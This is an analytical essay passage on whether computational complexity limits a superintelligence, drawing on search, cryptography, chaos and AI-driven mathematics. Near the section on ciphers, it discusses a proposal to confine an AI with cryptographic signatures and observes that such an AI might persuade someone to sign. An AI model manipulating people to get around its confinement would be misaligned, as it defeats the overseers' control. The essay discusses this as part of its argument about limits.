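Suppose each added part doubles the computation needed to design a machine, and today's engineers and computers can handle 100 parts. A superintelligence with a trillion times as much computing power could handle about 140. Getting from there to step 4 also requires assuming that the size of the largest solvable problem is a fair measure of ability, and that a modest lead in ability has only modest consequences.

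### The defenders

The technologist Ramez Naam gave an early version of this argument, which the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes and criticizes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam pointed out that a dollar buys trillions of times as much computing as in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the computation required rises so steeply with their size. He also suggested that designing a mind of intelligence N might take effort proportional to N^2. An AI of intelligence 2, twice that of the team that built it, could then design only a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, 70 percent of its own. Branwen answers that the AI could copy itself and get 100 percent. Naam's calculation assumes that every design starts from nothing, but his more general point, that each improvement may take more effort than the last, doesn't depend on that assumption.

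The AI researcher Toby Walsh made a more careful case in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), which gives six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence, one of them from computational complexity. If computing power doubles every year and the computation a problem needs doubles with each extra part, engineers can handle one more part each year. If the computation needed grows faster than exponentially, the yearly gain shrinks. Walsh acknowledged that AI mostly relies on heuristics, but argued that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problem well, even approximately. Håstad's theorem on satisfying seven-eighths of the clauses in a formula is a limit of this kind, if P and NP are different. But Walsh did not accept step 4. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and denied only that its intelligence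 would then grow exponentially.

The investment firm Pebblebed published a broader version of this argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. The essay objects that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", whereas complexity theorists have a precise notion of a hard problem that applies to every possible program. It argues that people face hard problems everywhere, and that a superintelligence would too. Engineers could also use these problems to confine an AI, as cryptographers use them to keep out attackers. For example, a machine might need a digital signature to unlock certain equipment, and it could not forge one however clever it was.

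This form of the argument is the most attractive because it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI. It shows that a superintelligence would have limits. But people and ants face the same hard problems, and people can do far more than ants. The essay would need a further argument to show that a superintelligence couldn't be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen uses combinatorial explosion to derive a different limit. He considers a utility function, a formula that gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is. Someone buying a product might care about its price, safety, reliability, looks and many other things, and the importance of each can depend on the others. With 24 criteria that are each either met or not, there are 2^24, or about 17 million, combinations to evaluate. With 100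 criteria, there are about 10^30. Heylighen concludes that no physical computer could work out a complete utility function for the real world. He therefore rejects the scenario in which a superintelligence pursues one fixed goal, such as making paperclips, at everyone's expense.

Heylighen's limit concerns judging outcomes, and it would remain even if finding plans took no computation. But a machine doesn't need a complete utility function to be effective. Shannon's chess formula left out almost everything about a position, and programs that use such formulas still win. Heylighen also believes that language models learn a sense of what is relevant from human writing, so his argument doesn't imply a limit on how capable they could become.

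### Worst cases and good-enough answers

Branwen thinks every premise of the argument is false or doubtful. Branwen first objects that the theorems behind step 2 usually concern programs that must always find the exact best answer, even for the hardest input. Relaxing any of those requirements can make a problem much easier.

For the travelling salesman problem, for example, the best methods with a general guarantee on running time take about 2^n steps for n cities, or around 10^25,858 steps for 85,900 cities. Yet researchers have found the shortest tour for a problem of that size and proved that it is the shortest. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they had a route by 2007 that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible.

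Large planning problems can be just as easy to solve. Branwen cites a satellite-scheduling problem with 989,250 possible actions and 20 steps. Choosing one action per step gives about 10^120 sequences, the same as Shannon's estimate for chess. The problem had nearly 20 million variables when translated into a logical formula. Jussi Rintanen's planner solved it in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a choice.

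Naam's example of protein folding also turned out to be easier than it looked. Finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard even in simplified models, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, trained on known structures, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. The proteins that biologists care about are unlikely to be the worst cases, because natural selection has probably eliminated proteins that fold too slowly to be useful to a cell.

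People can also change the problem. Branwen notes that a warehouse robot doesn't have to navigate as well as a person if someone puts barcodes on the floor. *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly argues that a theorem about every instance of a problem doesn't rule out solving a particular one by a shortcut, or finding a way not to need the solution.

These examples seriously weaken steps 1 and 2, but they are also a problem for anyone who expects huge gains from superintelligence. Where good approximations already exist, there is little room for improvement. Nobody, however intelligent, can shorten that world tour by more than 0.0474 percent. The largest gains have to come from tasks where today's methods fall far short of the best possible result and a better method exists.

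### What a modest lead is worth

Complexity theory describes how fast the computation needed grows as a problem gets larger, not how much is needed to begin with. Two systems can face the same exponential growth even if one works a million times faster. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP-complete problems quickly, as long as their imperfect heuristics were better than ours.

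In a contest, even a small lead can decide the result. A player who wins 52 percent of games has about a 90 percent chance of coming out ahead over 1,001 games. The same would apply to an investor or an army facing many similar decisions, provided that the results are independent and one early loss doesn't end the contest. With a larger lead, fewer games are enough. Using 2016 ratings, Branwen calculates that the best chess engine would score about 94 percent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches, ignoring draws.

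This reply doesn't cover every goal. A cure for a disease has to work, and being two percent better than other researchers doesn't help if everyone falls short. The odds games show that a lead in skill can also be too small to overcome a bad starting position.

Branwen's comparison with animals suggests that more neurons can have large effects even with diminishing returns. A person has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and each added neuron has presumably contributed less than the one before, yet people took over the planet. But neurons are only part of the explanation. Humans had large brains for hundreds of thousands of years before they built cities, and the main change in that time was the knowledge they accumulated and shared.

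A superintelligence also might not need to solve larger problems. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that effective computing power has been growing about tenfold a year through more hardware and more efficient programs. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, which adds only ten steps of lookahead to a search with ten options per step. But the same growth would let a company run ten billion times as many copies of a system that already works at a human level.

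Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of fast human-level systems would not count as superintelligence. Their view seems right for work that divides into parts, such as testing software or reading the medical literature. It is less clear for work that depends on one difficult idea, since a million copies of the same system may all miss it for the same reason.

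### Where improvement would stop

Walsh showed with a calculation that an AI could keep improving forever without its intelligence passing a fixed limit. If an AI increases its intelligence by half, then by half of that gain, and so on, its intelligence as a multiple of its starting level is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds 2.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that shrinking gains can add up without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any number, but it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. Each further unit requires about 2.7 times as many terms as the one before, which is the kind of growth that step 3 describes. The example refutes the claim that diminishing returns must lead to a ceiling, but it gives little reason to expect rapid progress.

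Yampolskiy has a better answer to the argument from complexity. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every instance, but a system doesn't have to solve them to be superintelligent, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also suggests that quantum computers or other new machines would avoid most of the limits, which is much too optimistic. When a search has no pattern to exploit, a quantum computer only reduces the number of tests to about its square root, and nobody knows how to build a machine that solves undecidable problems.

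Ord models the pace of improvement as dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the capability of an AI system that works on improving itself. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is 1/2, doubling the system's capability speeds up progress by only 41 percent, but capability still grows with the square of time and has no ceiling. Step 3 requires diminishing returns much harsher than these. If each unit of capability takes ten times as much computation as the last and the first takes a month, the second takes ten months and the third more than eight years, unless computing power also grows. If computing power grew tenfold every year, progress would settle at about one unit a year.

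Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth, but there is some evidence that research gets harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They argue that if AI systems could do the research, tenfold annual growth in effective computing would supply 18 times as many researchers in little more than a year. This argument holds for the thinking involved in research, but each of those researchers would still need laboratories and experiments.

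Growth that starts exponentially may also level off. Ord gives the equation dA/dt = kA − kA^2/K, in which A levels off at a ceiling K. When A is at one percent of K, growth is only one percent slower than it would be without a ceiling, so it is almost impossible to tell from early progress where growth will stop. Ord thinks the limit may be conceptual or practical, and could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

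He also describes a limit on speed. Each round of improvement takes time because someone has to design, train and test the next system. If a round can't take less than a month, then even a doubling in every round gives at most 12 doublings in a year, or about a 4,000-fold increase. This limit would apply even if improvements were easy to find.

So the known limits don't show how far intelligence could rise above the human level. Walsh conceded that human intelligence need not be close to any limit, though he saw equally little reason to think that the limits are far beyond it. Genewein and colleagues list complexity among the fundamental limits on a superintelligence, along with physics, logic and missing information, but they say it is hard to tell from these limits whether it could cure ageing, simulate a whole brain or restore the climate.

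### Problems that are hard in the typical case

Defenders of the argument can answer that some problems are hard almost every time, not just in the worst case. Ciphers are designed to be like this, because a cipher that was secure for only a few keys would be useless.

The widely used cipher AES has a version with 128-bit keys, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys. A computer that tested 10^18 keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. After decades of study, the best published attack on the full cipher reduces the work by a factor of only about four. With 256-bit keys, even Lloyd's ultimate laptop would need around seven billion billion years if it tested one key per operation.

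For some problems, mathematicians can prove that the typical case is as hard as the worst one. One example is the discrete logarithm problem, on which several older ciphers depend. A prime number p and a base g are public. Someone raises g to a secret power x and publishes the remainder after dividing by p. The task is to find x. Suppose p = 11, g = 2 and the published number is 9.

- The attacker picks a random number, say 3, and multiplies 9 by 2^3. The result is 72, which leaves a remainder of 6.
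- This new problem has the solution x + 3. Because the 3 was random, it is a random instance, however awkward the original was.
- If a program can solve the new instance, it finds that 2^9 = 512 leaves a remainder of 6, so x + 3 = 9 and x = 6.

If the program fails, the attacker picks another random number. For a given prime, either nearly all the instances are hard or none are, because a program that could quickly solve even one percent of them could solve any of them after about 100 attempts on average.

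The method can't show which of the two is true. Nobody has proved that discrete logarithms are hard for ordinary computers to find, or that any practical cipher is secure against every possible attack. A large enough quantum computer could find discrete logarithms quickly. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't establish that a cipher is secure, because it would only concern worst cases. Pebblebed admits that P and NP might be equal but otherwise treats hardness as proven, which overstates how much is known about ciphers.

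Experts have been confidently wrong about such problems before. In 1977, Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, estimated that breaking a number of about 125 digits into its prime factors would take 40 quadrillion years. His team challenged readers to factor a 129-digit number, and in 1994 a group of volunteers did it in under a year. Computers had become faster, but the main reason was better algorithms. The recent disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are another reason for caution, although the algorithms they use are useless at any practical size and don't threaten ciphers.

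Researchers have proved that typical problems are hard for some restricted methods. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that for nearly all random logical formulas with enough clauses, a standard proof method called resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that no solution exists. This limits programs that reason only by resolution, but another method might do better.

Long-range prediction is hard for a different reason. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. The real gain is probably smaller, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could set a limit that no improvement in measurement would overcome, and meteorologists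 now usually put it at about two weeks for day-to-day weather.

More computing can't make up for measurements that nobody took. Better methods can help, as DeepMind's GraphCast did in 2023. It produced a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute on one chip and beat the leading conventional model on about 90 percent of the measures tested. But this large saving in computing and useful gain in accuracy don't bring us any closer to forecasting the weather on a particular day two months ahead.

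Ciphers and chaotic systems are therefore the best evidence for the argument. But someone who can't solve a hard problem may be able to get around it. Branwen cites methods from the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency. The agency intercepted computers in the post to install bugs, stole keys, and exploited software mistakes, all without having to break a sound cipher. *10 quick takes about AGI* predicts that some ciphers would defeat even a superintelligence, but that this probably wouldn't matter much in practice. Pebblebed's proposal to use hard problems to confine an AI has the same weakness, because an AI that can't forge a signature might still be able to persuade someone to sign.

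Chaotic systems also leave alternatives to prediction. A farmer who can't predict the rain can build a reservoir. Branwen quotes a remark, usually attributed to von Neumann, that people will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

Sometimes, however, there is no way around the search. If an encrypted message is the only record of a fact and its owner has destroyed the key, neither burglary nor persuasion will recover the fact.

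### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics is a good place to test the argument because finding a proof is a search, checking one is usually much easier, and neither requires waiting for an experiment. If the computation needed for search kept machines from going far beyond people, this limit should be visible in mathematics.

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, argue that AI will not make it substantially easier to settle open questions:

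- Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics. A fair measure of its difficulty is the general problem of deciding whether a given statement follows from the accepted axioms.
- No program can solve this problem for every statement, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936. A program can list all possible proofs and check them one by one, but if the statement has no proof, it will go on forever.
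- A real computer can't do what no program can do, so finding proofs will remain inherently difficult.

Limiting the length of the proof makes the problem decidable but brings back the combinatorial explosion. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10^200 possible texts only 100 symbols long.

One objection that Dean and Naibo take especially seriously is that mathematicians don't choose their questions at random, and the ones they choose may be easier than the general problem. For example, testing whether a large number is prime is usually slow, but there is a much faster test for numbers of the form 2^m − 1. This objection seems decisive to me against the stronger reading of their conclusion. The theorem of Church and Turing applies to people using fixed rules as much as to computers, yet people have proved many theorems. The theorem therefore can't show how much better than people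 a machine might be.

They also discuss three cases in which computers had already settled open questions. In one, from 2016, Marijn Heule and his colleagues asked whether the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not from 1 to 7,825. There are around 10^2,355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers. Heule's team split the problem into about a million cases, which 800 processors finished in two days, producing a 200-terabyte proof.

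Dean and Naibo describe all three results as brute-force search, and say that such methods can decide only statements of low logical complexity, which are roughly those that a single example or a finite calculation can settle. "Brute force" is a strange name for a search that skipped nearly all of the 10^2,355 possible colourings, and Dean and Naibo themselves ask what the term means. But the statements in the cases they chose do have low logical complexity.

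It doesn't fit all of the larger claims of 2026. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the ETH disproofs, a proof from OpenAI that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. That conjecture implies that quantum computers can't gain an exponential advantage on most inputs to unstructured problems, measured only by how often they consult the input.

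A single example of a flow that breaks down would settle the Navier–Stokes question, but no single example could settle the other two. Disproving ETH requires showing that for every growth rate, however small, some program solves every 3-SAT formula at no more than that rate. Such a proof must cover infinitely many rates and, for each one, infinitely many formulas. If either of those two claims is correct, AI systems are no longer confined to statements of the kind Dean and Naibo described.

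Some of these claims have been checked more thoroughly than others. The ETH disproofs are very likely correct, though the organized review was still under way in early November. Genewein and colleagues describe the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture as formalized in Lean, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). The company warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

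If most of these solutions hold up, AI has already made some open questions much easier to settle. But a list of successes doesn't show how the cost grows with difficulty. A system might solve 722 problems out of 1,000 or out of a million, and it might spend a few dollars or a fortune on each. To measure the growth, researchers would need to fix the set of problems in advance, raise the budget in steps, and count the solutions at each budget level.

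*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) gives a theoretical model of how the growth could look. It describes an AI that generates candidate discoveries, checks them, and trains on the ones that pass. The model assumes that some discoveries are much easier to stumble on than others, with the chance of hitting the k-th easiest on each attempt proportional to 1/k^α, where α is greater than 1. The AI then needs on the order of D^α attempts to make D different discoveries. If α is 2, a thousand discoveries take about a million attempts, and ten thousand take about 100 million.

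In this model, each new discovery takes more attempts than the last, but the number doesn't grow exponentially. A hundred times as many attempts always yields ten times as many discoveries, whereas in an exponential search it would add only a fixed number of steps. The model treats a minor lemma and a famous theorem as one discovery each, and its central assumption may not hold for mathematics. Still, it shows that gains can require more and more attempts without becoming negligible.

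Avestimehr and colleagues also warn that an imperfect checker can accept more errors than discoveries. Suppose that of every 1,000 candidates, one is a new discovery and 500 are wrong, and that the checker accepts one percent of the wrong ones. The system then collects five errors for every discovery. When new discoveries become a hundred times rarer, the same checker accepts 500 errors for each one. A proof checker such as Lean accepts almost no false proofs, which is one reason to expect AI to progress faster in mathematics than in fields where checking is slow or unreliable.

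### The version that survives

Search costs limit a superintelligence only on tasks where typical instances are hard, an approximate answer is useless, and there is no other way to reach the goal. Recovering a destroyed 256-bit key almost certainly meets all three conditions. Planning delivery routes meets none of them, but a superintelligence could improve little on existing methods, which already find nearly optimal routes.

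Most valuable tasks fall somewhere in between, and theorems about worst cases don't show where. Designing a drug, for example, involves an enormous number of possible molecules, but many may work, and the success of AlphaFold suggests that parts of the search have patterns a program can learn. A superintelligence might find a promising molecule in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait years for clinical trial results, a delay unrelated to how hard the search is.
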